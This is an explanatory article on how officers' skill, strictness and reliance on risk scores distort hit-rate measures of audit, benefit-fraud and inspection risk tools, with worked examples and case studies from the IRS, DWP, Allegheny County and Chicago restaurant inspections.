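# Measuring the accuracy of risk tools in inspection and fraud detection when officers' judgement shapes the results

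## What a risk tool's hit rate measures

A risk tool is an algorithm that scores or ranks cases by the predicted chance of an offence, an error or fraud. Tax authorities use risk tools to pick returns for audit, benefit agencies to pick claims for review, and inspectorates and police forces to decide which premises or vehicles to look at. Agencies cannot check every case, so an officer (an auditor, inspector, caseworker or police officer) checks those that score highest.

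Agencies tend to judge a risk tool by what officers find. The basic statistic is the hit rate, the share of checked cases in which an officer recorded an offence. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tracks the complement, the no-change rate, which is the percentage of examinations that end without a change to the tax return. In its 2025 audit *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog for the IRS, calls this rate a key metric of how well the service selects returns.

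Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a tool to score requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, reports that it was around three times as effective at identifying fraud risk in 2024/25 as a random control group. DWP compares the hit rate among cases the tool selected with the hit rate among control cases, which are picked at random, whatever their score, and checked in the same way. The lift is the first rate divided by the second.

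A lift of three depends partly on the algorithm and partly on decisions officers make at several points between the scoring of a case and the recording of its result in the database. Those decisions can affect the lift as much as a large change to the tool would.

### From score to record

The IRS's Line Anomaly Recommender, which covers corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million, gives a risk score to each line of a tax return and another to the whole return before any officer examines the case. With some tools, though, earlier officers have already influenced the score. DWP trained its advances model on the outcomes of past requests, so its scores reflect what caseworkers found or missed at the time. The Line Anomaly Recommender looks for returns that deviate from the expected pattern and does not depend on past audits in this way.

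A return with a high score then becomes a flagged case, meaning one that the tool has selected for checking. At the IRS, human classifiers review the tool's output, and the returns they rate as high risk go to the field if it has capacity. Classifiers who are good at spotting false alarms will raise the share of offences among the cases they pass on, while those who misjudge cases will lower it. Either way, the agency learns outcomes only for the cases that someone chose to check. This problem is known as selective labels and needs its own methods.

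Then the examiner searches. For individual returns, a separate IRS model recommends three issues, and the examiner and their manager can add or remove issues. An experienced examiner with two days will find things that a recruit with an afternoon would miss. Some offences are hard for anybody to find. TIGTA attributes the high no-change rate in large partnership audits partly to structure, because many partnerships have several tiers of connected partnerships and thousands of partners, and the IRS struggles to trace transactions through them. Some of those "no change" audits presumably missed an offence. The flag can also affect the search, since an officer who knows about it may search for longer, or may look only at what the tool flagged.

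Officers have to judge the facts that a search turns up. For example, one examiner may disallow a travel deduction that has little paperwork to support it, while another allows it. They differ in strictness, which is an officer's tendency to record a given set of facts as an offence. Officers may also show automation bias, which means deferring to the tool's flag when their own judgement or other evidence would have led to a better decision.

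Finally, the examiner closes the case and lists each adjustment by issue and amount on a form. Each entry records an offence or error that an officer wrote down, which may differ from what was there. IRS management told TIGTA that examinations without a change tend to close sooner, so a hit rate computed while many cases are still open will be too low.

In *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972), the statistician W. Edwards Deming wrote that all anyone ever has from an inspection is "marks on paper", and that one must presume different inspectors will produce different marks from the same items. He thought inspection data still had value, but that anyone using them has to understand the process that produces them.

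### The hit-rate formula

Four quantities describe that process.

- The offence rate, p, is the share of cases in which an offence is really present.
- The detection rate, d, is the share of real offences that an officer who checks the case finds and records.
- The false-finding rate, f, is the share of compliant cases in which an officer records an offence.
- The hit rate, h, is the share of checked cases with a recorded finding.

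Suppose officers check N cases. Offences are present in pN of them, and officers record a fraction d of those, which makes p·d·N findings. The remaining (1 − p)N cases are compliant, and officers record an offence in a fraction f of them anyway, which adds (1 − p)·f·N. Dividing the total by N gives

h = p·d + (1 − p)·f

The tool's ranking and the officers' choice of which flagged cases to pursue enter this formula only through p. Search and judgement enter through d and f. The agency observes only h. A low h might mean that there was little to find or that the officers found little of it. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) also observe in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* that, in delegated monitoring generally, detection statistics alone need not show how good the monitoring is.

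Epidemiologists use an identical formula for imperfect diagnostic tests, where d is the test's sensitivity and f is one minus its specificity. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, review the standard correction, which solves the formula for p:

p = (h − f) / (d − f)

If d equals f, the denominator is zero and the correction fails. Officers would then record offences as often in compliant cases as in guilty ones, so their records would contain no information about p.

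A medical example in the same paper shows how large the correction can be. Of 225 pregnant participants in an East African survey, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Validation data put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%, which gives a corrected prevalence of 2.4%. A false-positive rate of about 3% therefore made the apparent prevalence more than double the corrected one. The corrected estimate is also very imprecise. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the validation data included only 32 people without HIV.

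A laboratory assay can settle whether a rapid test was right, but inspection agencies have nothing comparable for checking most audits. Edwards and colleagues suggest that a lack of good information on sensitivity and specificity is perhaps the largest barrier to using the correction even in epidemiology. Without that information, a hit rate only bounds the offence rate. If officers never record false findings and the hit rate is 24%, the offence rate could be anywhere from 24%, if officers catch every offence, to 100%, if they catch about one in four.

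### One tool, four lifts

Suppose 30% of flagged cases and 10% of control cases involve an offence, so the true lift is 3. Assume for now that officers record no false findings (f = 0). Officer A detects 80% of offences and officer B detects 40%.

If A gets the flagged cases and B gets the controls, A records a finding in 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% of cases and B in 0.10 × 0.40 = 4%, so the measured lift is 6. If they swap, the hit rate is 12% for flagged cases and 8% for controls, and the measured lift falls to 1.5. A manager who saw only these figures would consider the tool excellent under the first assignment and barely worth running under the second.

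This can happen even if the officers do not differ. Suppose every officer detects 80% of offences when they know a case is flagged and 50% otherwise, because they search harder when they expect to find something. The hit rates are then 24% and 5%, a lift of 4.8.

| Who searches, and how hard | Detection, flagged | Detection, control | Hit rate, flagged | Hit rate, control | Measured lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
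| A checks flagged cases, B controls | 80% | 40% | 24% | 4% | 6 |
| B checks flagged cases, A controls | 40% | 80% | 12% | 8% | 1.5 |
| All officers search flagged cases harder | 80% | 50% | 24% | 5% | 4.8 |
| Equal detection | 60% | 60% | 18% | 6% | 3 |

When f = 0, the measured lift equals the true lift multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates, so the errors in the table are a doubling, a halving and an inflation by 1.6. When the detection rates are equal, the measured lift is correct, even though both hit rates are well below the true offence rates of 30% and 10%. An evaluator who only wants the lift therefore doesn't need to know how good the officers are, provided they are equally good on both groups of cases.

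Unequal assignment is common among agencies. Many managers would send their best people to the cases that look worst. The IRS did something closer to the reverse when it deployed the Line Anomaly Recommender to find returns for new examination employees. If newcomers detect less than their colleagues, comparing their results with those of experienced examiners on other returns would understate how well the tool selects returns.

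DWP's arrangement is closest to the table's last row. Its staff receive a mix of high-risk and control referrals, without a risk rating or any indication that the model generated them. If staff treat both kinds alike, and false findings are rare, the reported factor of three is a fair estimate of the true lift. The lift doesn't show how common fraud is. DWP has told a parliamentary committee that it has no formal random enquiry programme to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent advance requests, and that it infers the amount from wider fraud statistics. Its estimate for 2024/25 is £0 to £60 million on £0.8 billion of advances, or up to 7.5% by value, and a lift of three is compatible with almost any rate in that range. DWP's Permanent Secretary wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the model's effectiveness assessment in July 2026, so the reported lift may have changed.

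Selection by officers can distort the lift even when detection is equal. In the 60% row, if officers pursue only half of the flagged cases, and offences are present in 40% of the cases they pursue and 20% of those they drop, the flagged hit rate rises from 18% to 24% and the lift from 3 to 4. The tool flagged the same cases as before, so the increase comes entirely from the officers' selection.

### When officers record offences that are not there

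If officers sometimes record offences in compliant cases, treating flagged and control cases equally no longer guarantees the right lift. Suppose officers still detect 60% of offences in both groups but also record an offence in 5% of compliant cases. The hit rate becomes 0.18 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 21.5% among flagged cases and 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5% among controls, so the measured lift drops from 3 to about 2. A larger share of controls are compliant, so false findings add more to their hit rate and bring the two rates closer together.

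The share of recorded findings that are real also differs between the groups. This share is p·d / h, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives under its medical name, positive predictive value. In the example, it is 84% for flagged cases and 57% for controls, so an evaluator who accepts every recorded finding would be wrong on 16% of the findings among flagged cases and 43% of those among controls.

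Hit rates are even less reliable if officers are stricter with flagged cases. With a useless tool, offences might be present in 10% of flagged cases and 10% of controls. Suppose officers detect 60% of offences in both groups. They record no false findings among controls, but they give flagged cases less benefit of the doubt and record an offence in 10% of the compliant ones. The hit rates are then 15% for flagged cases and 6% for controls, which gives a measured lift of 2.5 even though the tool has no ability to rank cases.

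The medical correction can handle this in principle. Edwards and colleagues apply it separately within each group they compare, using that group's own sensitivity and specificity, and they use a single pair of values only where they can assume that the errors do not differ between groups. For a risk tool, the evaluator would need separate values of d and f for flagged cases and controls, which would be difficult for an agency that has estimated neither.

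### Why a recorded finding is a proxy

Machine-learning researchers often use "ground truth" to mean the known answers against which they check a model's predictions. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues argue in *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) that in many public decisions the available answers are proxies. They distinguish the outcome that decision-makers care about from the label in the data, and use the term "outcome measurement error" for a systematic difference between them.

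How much of that error comes from the decision-maker varies by field. In lending and bail, the person who acted on the score does not have to go looking for the outcome. Missed loan payments show up in the bank's ledger whether or not the loan officer was diligent, and missed court dates are known whatever the judge thought of the risk. Both labels still have gaps, since banks never learn how refused applicants would have repaid, and it is debatable whether default is a good measure of creditworthiness. Re-arrest, which researchers use as a proxy for reoffending, is a harder case. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that it may reflect reporting practices and overpolicing as well as crime.

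A recorded finding in an inspection depends even more directly on the officer, because the person who acts on the flag also produces the label. An audit cannot change whether last year's return understated income, but it does change whether the database contains a finding. If officers search flagged cases harder, the errors in the labels will be correlated with the tool's output. A larger sample will not remove the resulting bias, because it reduces only random error.

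In the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues take from earlier work on child welfare, you imagine a model that predicts the available label perfectly and consider which worries would remain. For example, two kinds of tax return might each have an offence rate of 20%. In one kind the offence is a missing receipt, which auditors detect 90% of the time. In the other it is hidden income, which they detect 30% of the time. The hit rates are then 18% and 6%, the same as in the equal-detection row of the table. A model that predicted recorded findings perfectly would rate the first kind of return as three times as risky as the second, even though offences are equally common in both.

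TIGTA suggests that the IRS compare the issues its model recommends with the adjustments examiners make, and refine the model to stop recommending an issue that is consistently unproductive. This is sensible if examiners would find the problem when it exists, but if they tend to miss it, the refined model would stop recommending an issue that is present in the returns.

Liu and colleagues distinguish outcomes that nobody can observe from outcomes that an agency could measure but does not, for practical reasons. Many offences in tax, benefits and inspection seem to be of the second kind, which is somewhat encouraging. A longer audit or a second inspector can often find what the first one missed, though this costs more.

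### The tool alone and the tool with its officers

People who ask whether a risk tool works may want to know how well it ranks cases or how well officers do with it. People often use a single hit rate for both.

To assess ranking, an evaluator checks whether flagged cases have a higher offence rate than other cases. Differences in officers' skill and effort can distort this comparison, so the evaluator wants to remove their effect. The result informs decisions about the algorithm, such as whether to retrain or replace it, which of two vendors' products to buy, and how high to set the score that triggers a flag.

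Measuring how well officers do with the tool means comparing what the agency achieves with it to what it would have achieved without it. This comparison should include the effects of officers' reactions to the flag. An agency needs this evidence to decide whether to roll out a tool, whether to show officers the score, and whether money would be better spent on training. In the running example, raising detection on flagged cases from 40% to 80% doubles the number of findings. A new tool would have to raise the offence rate among flagged cases from 30% to 60% to achieve the same increase.

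A tool that ranks cases well does not necessarily improve outcomes. Liu and colleagues point out that a perfect predictor may change nothing if decision-makers ignore it. They cite a large pilot in which researchers randomised caseworkers' access to a tool that recommended employment programmes, and the caseworkers largely ignored its recommendations. They add that a weak predictor could in theory still improve outcomes by increasing oversight or making decisions more consistent.

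The two answers differ widely in the case where officers search flagged cases harder. The measured lift of 4.8 overstates how well the tool ranks cases, because its true lift is 3. The officers do find 240 offences in every 1,000 flagged cases, 90 more than they would have found with the effort they put into controls. But the agency's gain depends on what the officers would have found without the tool, and they would hardly have picked cases at random. Suppose that offences are present in 25% of the cases they would have chosen themselves, and that they would have searched those as hard as the flagged ones. They would have found 200 offences per 1,000 checks, so the tool gives the agency one-fifth more findings, before counting the cost of running it.

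Counting findings may not be the right way to measure a risk tool. When the IRS piloted a model for selecting individual returns, the results suggested more tax assessed per examination hour but also a higher no-change rate. The model looked better by revenue but worse by hit rate, which gives a trivial error the same weight as a huge one. IRS management had not decided whether to deploy the model when TIGTA reported in May 2025. TIGTA also found that the IRS lacked sufficient processes for telling whether its deployed models did better than earlier methods. The IRS had run pilots with random sampling and controls for its individual-return models, but only before implementation.

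According to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, by Britain's National Audit Office, the department relied on the factor of three when it concluded that keeping the advances model running was reasonable and proportionate. DWP's own analysis had also shown that the model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review, which made them more likely to have to find and supply extra evidence. The factor of three is evidence about ranking. DWP also credits the model with contributing to a fall of more than half in the estimated scale of advances fraud, but this wider effect is much harder to assess because the department runs several other controls on advances and infers the level of fraud without a programme of random checks to measure it.

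## How officers respond to a risk score

Some officers rely on a risk score too much and others too little, and either habit can change the hit rate while the tool's ranking stays the same. In *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, a chapter on AI in law enforcement, Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025) use the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where officers neither stubbornly reject recommendations nor complacently accept them.

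### Errors of commission and omission

Much of the research on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and healthcare. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation and overlook evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an invasive test that the patient does not need. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. The standard example is a pilot who relies on automated cues and stops looking for information independently.

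A tax examiner could make both errors on one return by disallowing a legitimate travel deduction that the tool marked as suspicious and missing undeclared rental income that it didn't mark. In the hit-rate formula, errors of commission raise the false-finding rate f, and errors of omission lower the detection rate d.

In the earlier example, offences are present in 30% of flagged cases and 10% of controls, and officers detect 60% of them in both groups, so the measured lift is 3. If officers can see the scores, they might start to record an offence in 10% of the compliant flagged cases. They might also search low-scoring cases less carefully, which cuts detection among controls to 45%. The hit rates would then be 25% and 4.5%, and the measured lift would rise to 5.6.

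The usual explanation for automation bias is that people use the score as a shortcut and stop looking for information once they have it. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased overreliance, and many inspectors face both. They also cite work by Skitka and colleagues, who found that social accountability reduced automation bias. That finding may not apply to an agency where officers must justify departing from the score but never have to justify following it, because that kind of accountability would probably push them towards the tool.

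### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a tool's output because it comes from an algorithm. In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. Some preferred human judgement even with clear evidence that the algorithm was more accurate. Giving people some control over the algorithm countered this aversion.

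Officers have many chances to lose confidence in a risk tool, even one that works well. If offences are present in 30% of flagged cases and 10% of all cases, an officer who checks ten flagged cases will find nothing wrong in about seven or more of them. Unless somebody shows officers the results for control cases, they can't see that random checks would have found nothing at least nine times in ten.

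De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task indicates which bias will dominate. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where the answer already exists, and algorithm aversion in prognostic ones, such as predicting who will be rearrested. Most audits and inspections are diagnostic, since last year's tax return either understates income or it doesn't, so automation bias may be the bigger worry. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the pattern partly reflects which tasks each group of researchers chose to study.

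### Measuring how officers change their minds

An agency can easily compute how often its officers agree with the score, but high agreement alone does not prove automation bias. Suppose officers decide whether each file contains an error and are right 80% of the time, while the tool is right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, officers who have never seen the score will still agree with it in 74% of files: both will be right in 72% and both wrong in 2%. If officers and the tool were each right 97.5% of the time, and their mistakes were still unrelated, they would agree on 95% of files.

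To detect influence, an evaluator has to measure how judgements change when officers see the score:

1. Assemble test files for which the correct answer is known.
2. Give officers each file without the score and record their judgement.
3. Show them the score and record their judgement again.
4. Count the switches separately for files where the score was right and files where it was wrong.

The correct answers have to come from something better than an ordinary check, such as a much longer audit or a panel of senior inspectors. Otherwise the answers will include the officers' usual mistakes.

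Suppose officers err in 20% of files on their own. After seeing the score, they err in 8% of files where it is right and 45% where it is wrong. If the tool is right 90% of the time, it scores 900 of 1,000 test files correctly. In those files, the officers' errors fall from 180 to 72 after they see the score, so they have switched to the correct answer in 108. In the other 100, their errors rise from 20 to 45, so they have abandoned a correct answer in 25. Total errors fall from 200 (20% of files) to 117 (11.7%).

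If the same officers get a tool that is right only 60% of the time, they correct 72 errors and make 100 new ones. Their error rate rises from 20% to 22.8%.

| Per 1,000 files | Tool right 90% of the time | Tool right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before seeing the score | 200 | 200 |
| Switches to the correct answer | 108 | 72 |
| Switches to the wrong answer | 25 | 100 |
| Errors after seeing the score | 117 | 228 |
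| Agreement with the score, before | 74% | 56% |
| Agreement with the score, after | 87% | 73% |
| Share of disagreements in which officers switch | 51% | 39% |

With both tools, when the officers disagree with a score, they switch to it more often if it is right (60% of the time) than if it is wrong (31%). With the less accurate tool, they still make worse decisions than they would without a score. They also agree with that tool less often and switch less often overall, so a manager who treated high agreement as the sign of automation bias would investigate the wrong tool.

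With these figures, the officers' error rate with the score is 0.08a + 0.45(1 − a), where a is the share of files in which the score is right. This equals 0.20, their error rate without the score, when a = 0.25 / 0.37, so the break-even accuracy is about 68%. Below that, these officers would do better without the score.

This calculation assumes that officers respond to both tools in the same way. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that how much people rely on a tool varies with the accuracy they observe and the accuracy they have been told about, so officers might learn to discount the worse tool. They would learn slowly, because they seldom find out what they missed.

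Break-even accuracy is a particular concern with risk tools because a flag can help officers choose cases and still be a poor indication of whether any one case contains an offence. If 30% of flagged cases contain an offence, an officer who assumes that every flagged case does will be wrong about 70% of them.

Recording officers' judgement before they see the score matters because some files are hard to judge. Even without the score, officers might have erred in 45% of the wrongly scored files and 17% of the rest. If the tool is right 90% of the time, their overall error rate would be about 20%. In that case, the wrong scores would have caused no errors.

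Officers who judge a case before and after seeing the score may change their minds just because they looked twice, so the evaluator needs a comparison group that looks twice without seeing a score. Asking for a first judgement may also alter how officers use the score, which the evaluator can check by adding a group that sees the score from the start. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (the later paper by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova with that main title) reports that system designers have asked for first judgements to reduce over- and underreliance, with mixed results.

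When a tool is accurate, the rate of harmful switching has to be estimated from few judgements. In the example, only 80 of the 1,000 judgements can be used, so the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. An evaluator can include extra files with wrong scores and reweight the results, but officers who notice how often the score is wrong will probably start to distrust it.

Experiments that give officers all the facts on one page will also tend to understate errors of omission, because officers in the field often miss an offence by not opening the right ledger. Setting a time limit and letting officers choose which documents to open would make the test more like the job.

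### Experiments on police advice and selective adherence

*Just like I thought*, by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, tested how Dutch police officers respond to an AI system's advice. In a 2021 online survey, 124 officers read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose one of two locations from which to help fence off the area. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the locations.

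The researchers first interviewed officers to learn which location fitted their professional judgement. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, officers expect the offenders to escape by highway in a fast car. The experiment randomised whether the system recommended the location officers were expected to favour and whether it gave a reason.

Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. Without an explanation, trust averaged 5.26 for recommendations that matched the expected judgement and 4.73 for those that didn't. With an explanation, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Matching the expected judgement had a statistically significant effect on trust, but providing an explanation did not. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 27% higher odds of following the recommendation.

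Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias, and that they trust only recommendations that confirm what they already thought. The second claim seems too strong, because officers' average trust in advice that went against their expected judgement was still above the midpoint of the scale.

The design also can't rule out automation bias. The researchers did not score either location as right or wrong, so the experiment could not measure errors. They inferred what officers thought from the interviews rather than from each officer's first answer, and their analysis left out a group that had received no recommendation. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how many officers went to the recommended location because of the recommendation, since an officer who would have headed for the highway anyway counts as following advice to go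 there.

Selective adherence, or following a tool mainly when it agrees with what one already believed, can also involve stereotypes. In an earlier experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, which Selten and colleagues discuss, participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance. The experiment found no evidence of automation bias when the prediction contradicted other evidence. But participants were inclined to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Advice from an algorithm and from a human expert had similar effects, so the problem may have little to do with algorithms.

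Selective adherence in an inspection agency would distort comparisons between groups. Suppose 30% of flagged businesses in each of two groups have committed an offence, and officers detect 60% of these offences in both groups. If officers record false offences in 10% of the compliant businesses in a group they distrust, and in 2% of those in the other, the hit rates will be 25% and 19.4%. The tool will appear to work better for the distrusted group. If the agency then retrains the tool on these findings, businesses in that group will tend to get higher scores.

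Explanations may not help officers make better use of a risk score. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports an experiment in which retired police officers and lay users worked with a predictive policing system that came with text explanations, visual explanations or a hybrid of the two. The hybrid raised the retired officers' trust but did not lead to better decisions, and none of the three formats helped participants reach an appropriate level of trust. Asking officers how much they trust a tool is therefore a poor substitute for testing how they use it.

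### Child-protection workers who saw wrong scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced unusually direct evidence about real decisions. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool predicts the chance that each child will be placed outside the home and that someone will report the family again. It converts these predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool marks the case as a mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without one.

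The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen incorrect scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what they did.

Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory and 57% of those marked by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those with a higher recalculated score and around 30% of the rest. After investigation, the county accepted more than half of the cases scored too low for services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

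The workers also took some account of the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at around 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers coped well partly because they could still consult the call itself and the county's records, which contained the correct information, and because they had learned the job before the tool existed. People hired later might not do as well. The tool showed only a score, and the researchers think that showing its inputs too could have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from looking at the original records.

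In this study, a score is wrong if it differs from what the model would have calculated with correct inputs. The recalculated score is still a prediction and could be wrong about the child.

Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed the episode with regression models and found that they could partly predict the size of the error from other features of the case. Wrongly scored cases may therefore have differed in real risk from correctly scored ones with the same recalculated score. Only 41 cases in their data carried the mandatory mark by mistake. A share of 57% measured on 41 cases has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the nine-point gap between 66% and 57%.

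Fogliato and colleagues also compared the wrongly marked cases with similar cases that had no mark. Workers seemed more likely to investigate the wrongly marked ones, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result was statistically significant at the 1% level the researchers used, and they describe the pattern as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

The earlier finding is compatible with this one. Workers can investigate wrongly marked cases less often than rightly marked ones, which means they are not following the mark blindly, and still investigate them more often than they would have without the mark. Automation bias concerns the comparison with what workers would have done without the mark, and there is little data on that. There is much stronger evidence that workers avoided errors of omission. Both analyses found that workers investigated cases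 that had been scored too low at high rates, and that many of those families did need services.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that running an experiment of this kind as a randomised field trial would be unethical, although an agency could randomise whether workers see a correct score at all. The study also examines which cases workers chose to pursue, so it provides little evidence on how hard an inspector searches once a case is open or what the inspector then records.

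### How a score changes the weight given to risk

A risk score may change people's decisions even when it doesn't change their estimates of the risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) separated these two effects in an online experiment with 2,140 lay participants in the United States. Roughly half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest considered whether to approve government loans for home improvements. In each setting, only some participants saw a risk score.

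About a quarter of the participants estimated risks and the rest made decisions. Green and Chen did not ask anyone to do both, because asking decision-makers to estimate a risk would have drawn their attention to it. They used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the decision-makers perceived. In the switching procedure, first asking officers for the probability of an offence could also draw their attention to risk, so it is safer to ask for the decision they would normally make.

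In the loans setting, the score reduced participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate, but it did not significantly change the rejection rate, which was 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. Green and Chen calculated by simulation that the rate would have dropped from about 22% to 15% if the score had affected only the estimates. However, participants also became more cautious at any given level of perceived risk. For an applicant with a perceived default risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it.

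In the pretrial setting, the score made participants more sensitive to differences in risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30%, and raised it by 8.7 points for one with a perceived risk of 60%. Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

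Green and Chen acknowledge that an online experiment with lay people does not show how experts make real decisions. They think the results are still informative because other research has found many of the same biases in judges and financial professionals. But the effects may be much larger or smaller among trained officers, and the patterns already differed between the two settings.

A high score could similarly make an inspector stricter, so that they record a borderline offence they would have let pass in a low-scoring case. An evaluator can detect this by giving officers the same borderline file with different scores. But the agency would have to decide how strict its officers should be before it could count the changed decisions as right or wrong.

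## Separating officers' skill and strictness from the offences they find

Officers differ in skill and strictness even when they don't see a risk score. Chicago's restaurant inspections are an unusually well-documented example, because the city published the data and code behind its risk tool and two groups of outside researchers examined them.

Chicago has about three dozen food inspectors, known as sanitarians, and more than 15,000 food establishments. In 2015 its public health department began using a model that predicts whether a routine inspection will find a critical violation, such as food at an unsafe temperature. The department still inspects every establishment but uses the model to order the visits, so that inspectors reach the riskiest places first.

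### The Chicago model and its inspectors

In the test described in the City of Chicago's *Food Inspection Forecasting*, inspectors visited 1,637 establishments in the usual order in September and October 2014 and recorded critical violations at 258 of them. Analysts then used the model to score each establishment and reordered the same inspections by predicted risk. The first half of the reordered schedule contained 69% of the establishments with violations, compared with 55% for the first half of the actual schedule, and the violations came about seven and a half days earlier on average. The inspectors had no scores when they made their visits, so automation bias can't have affected this result.

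PBS's *Chicago revamps restaurant inspections by tapping into social media* reported a 25% increase in the rate of finding violations. But the total found was 258 under both schedules, and only the timing changed.

*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) was the first independent analysis of the city's model. The city had trained the model on 17,075 inspections from September 2011 to April 2014, of which 14.1% found a critical violation. To protect inspectors' identities, the city sorted them into six groups named after colours and used the group as a predictor. The share of inspections that found a critical violation ranged from 2.4% to 40.6% across the groups.

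| Inspector group | Inspections | Hit rate | Coefficient in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 1,174 | 40.6% | 1.555 |
| Blue | 2,897 | 26.5% | 0.950 |
| Orange | 3,769 | 13.6% | 0.202 |
| Green | 4,595 | 9.5% | −0.244 |
| Yellow | 2,762 | 5.8% | −0.697 |
| Brown | 1,878 | 2.4% | −1.306 |

Chance cannot explain such a wide gap. Three dozen inspectors would average nearly 500 inspections each. If they all had a true hit rate of 14%, almost all their recorded rates would fall between 11% and 17%.

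The inspector's group was also the model's most influential predictor. Each coefficient is a change in the log-odds of a critical violation. The purple coefficient multiplies the odds by 4.7, while a critical or serious violation at the last inspection multiplies them by about 1.4 to 1.5. For a restaurant that would otherwise have a 10% chance of a critical violation, the predicted chance rises to 34% in the purple group and falls to 3% in the brown group. In the two-month test, the model put all 99 restaurants in the purple group among the first 234 inspections.

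Ranking inspections only by the inspector's group would do well on the city's measure. In the training data, scheduling the purple group's inspections first, then the blue group's, and so on down to brown would place about 76% of the recorded violations in the first half of the schedule. That figure is somewhat inflated because the city formed the groups from the inspectors' own results. It also covers different months from the 69%. Still, a tool with no information about restaurants could apparently have done about as well on this test as the city's model.

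Singh, Shah and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* that the simulation changed the date of each inspection but kept the original inspector. Scheduling the purple group's visits earlier therefore moved many recorded violations earlier, whatever the state of the restaurants. The department could hardly follow such a schedule, because the other inspectors would have little to do while the purple group worked. If it gave some of the purple group's visits to other inspectors, they might record far fewer violations. Singh and colleagues conclude that part of the model's measured gain may be illusory.

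### Whether the inspectors or the restaurants differ

Chicago's inspectors tend to work in particular parts of the city, so the purple group might simply have inspected worse restaurants. The purple group did 98% of its inspections in the central, North and Far North areas and none in the Northwest or Southwest, where the brown group did more than 40% of its work.

To separate the two explanations, Singh and colleagues looked at restaurants that inspectors from at least two groups had visited. Hit rates at these restaurants ranged from 2.5% for the brown group to 40.2% for the purple group, almost the same range as overall. The comparison is inconclusive because the purple group's restaurants may have overlapped mostly with the blue group's and very little with the brown group's.

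Their comparison of successive visits to the same restaurant is more convincing. When a purple and a brown inspector visited one after the other, the purple inspector was much more likely than the brown inspector to be the only one who recorded a violation. This was true whichever went first, and the other pairs of groups showed the same pattern. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to the inspectors.

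That still doesn't explain what the inspectors were doing differently. Singh and colleagues point out that an inspector who sees a problem can cite the restaurant or help the owner fix it during the visit. If the violation is fixed but not recorded, the detection rate falls as much as if the inspector had missed it, although the effect on public health is very different.

An agency can measure strictness separately from skill by giving all its officers the same written facts and photographs and asking what they would record. The test involves no searching, so differences in their answers come from judgement. If two officers agree on the test but have very different hit rates on similar cases in the field, they probably differ in how they search.

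Kannan and colleagues cite similar findings from elsewhere. A study of 167,574 restaurant inspections in Tennessee found large differences among 190 inspectors who had each done at least 100. In Seattle and the surrounding county, inspectors judged temperature violations consistently but were inconsistent in the overall scores they gave. Using a thermometer presumably leaves less room for judgement, but inspectors can still differ. In Chicago, the purple group appeared to have the highest hit rate for food temperature too.

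### Which inspector the model's variable describes

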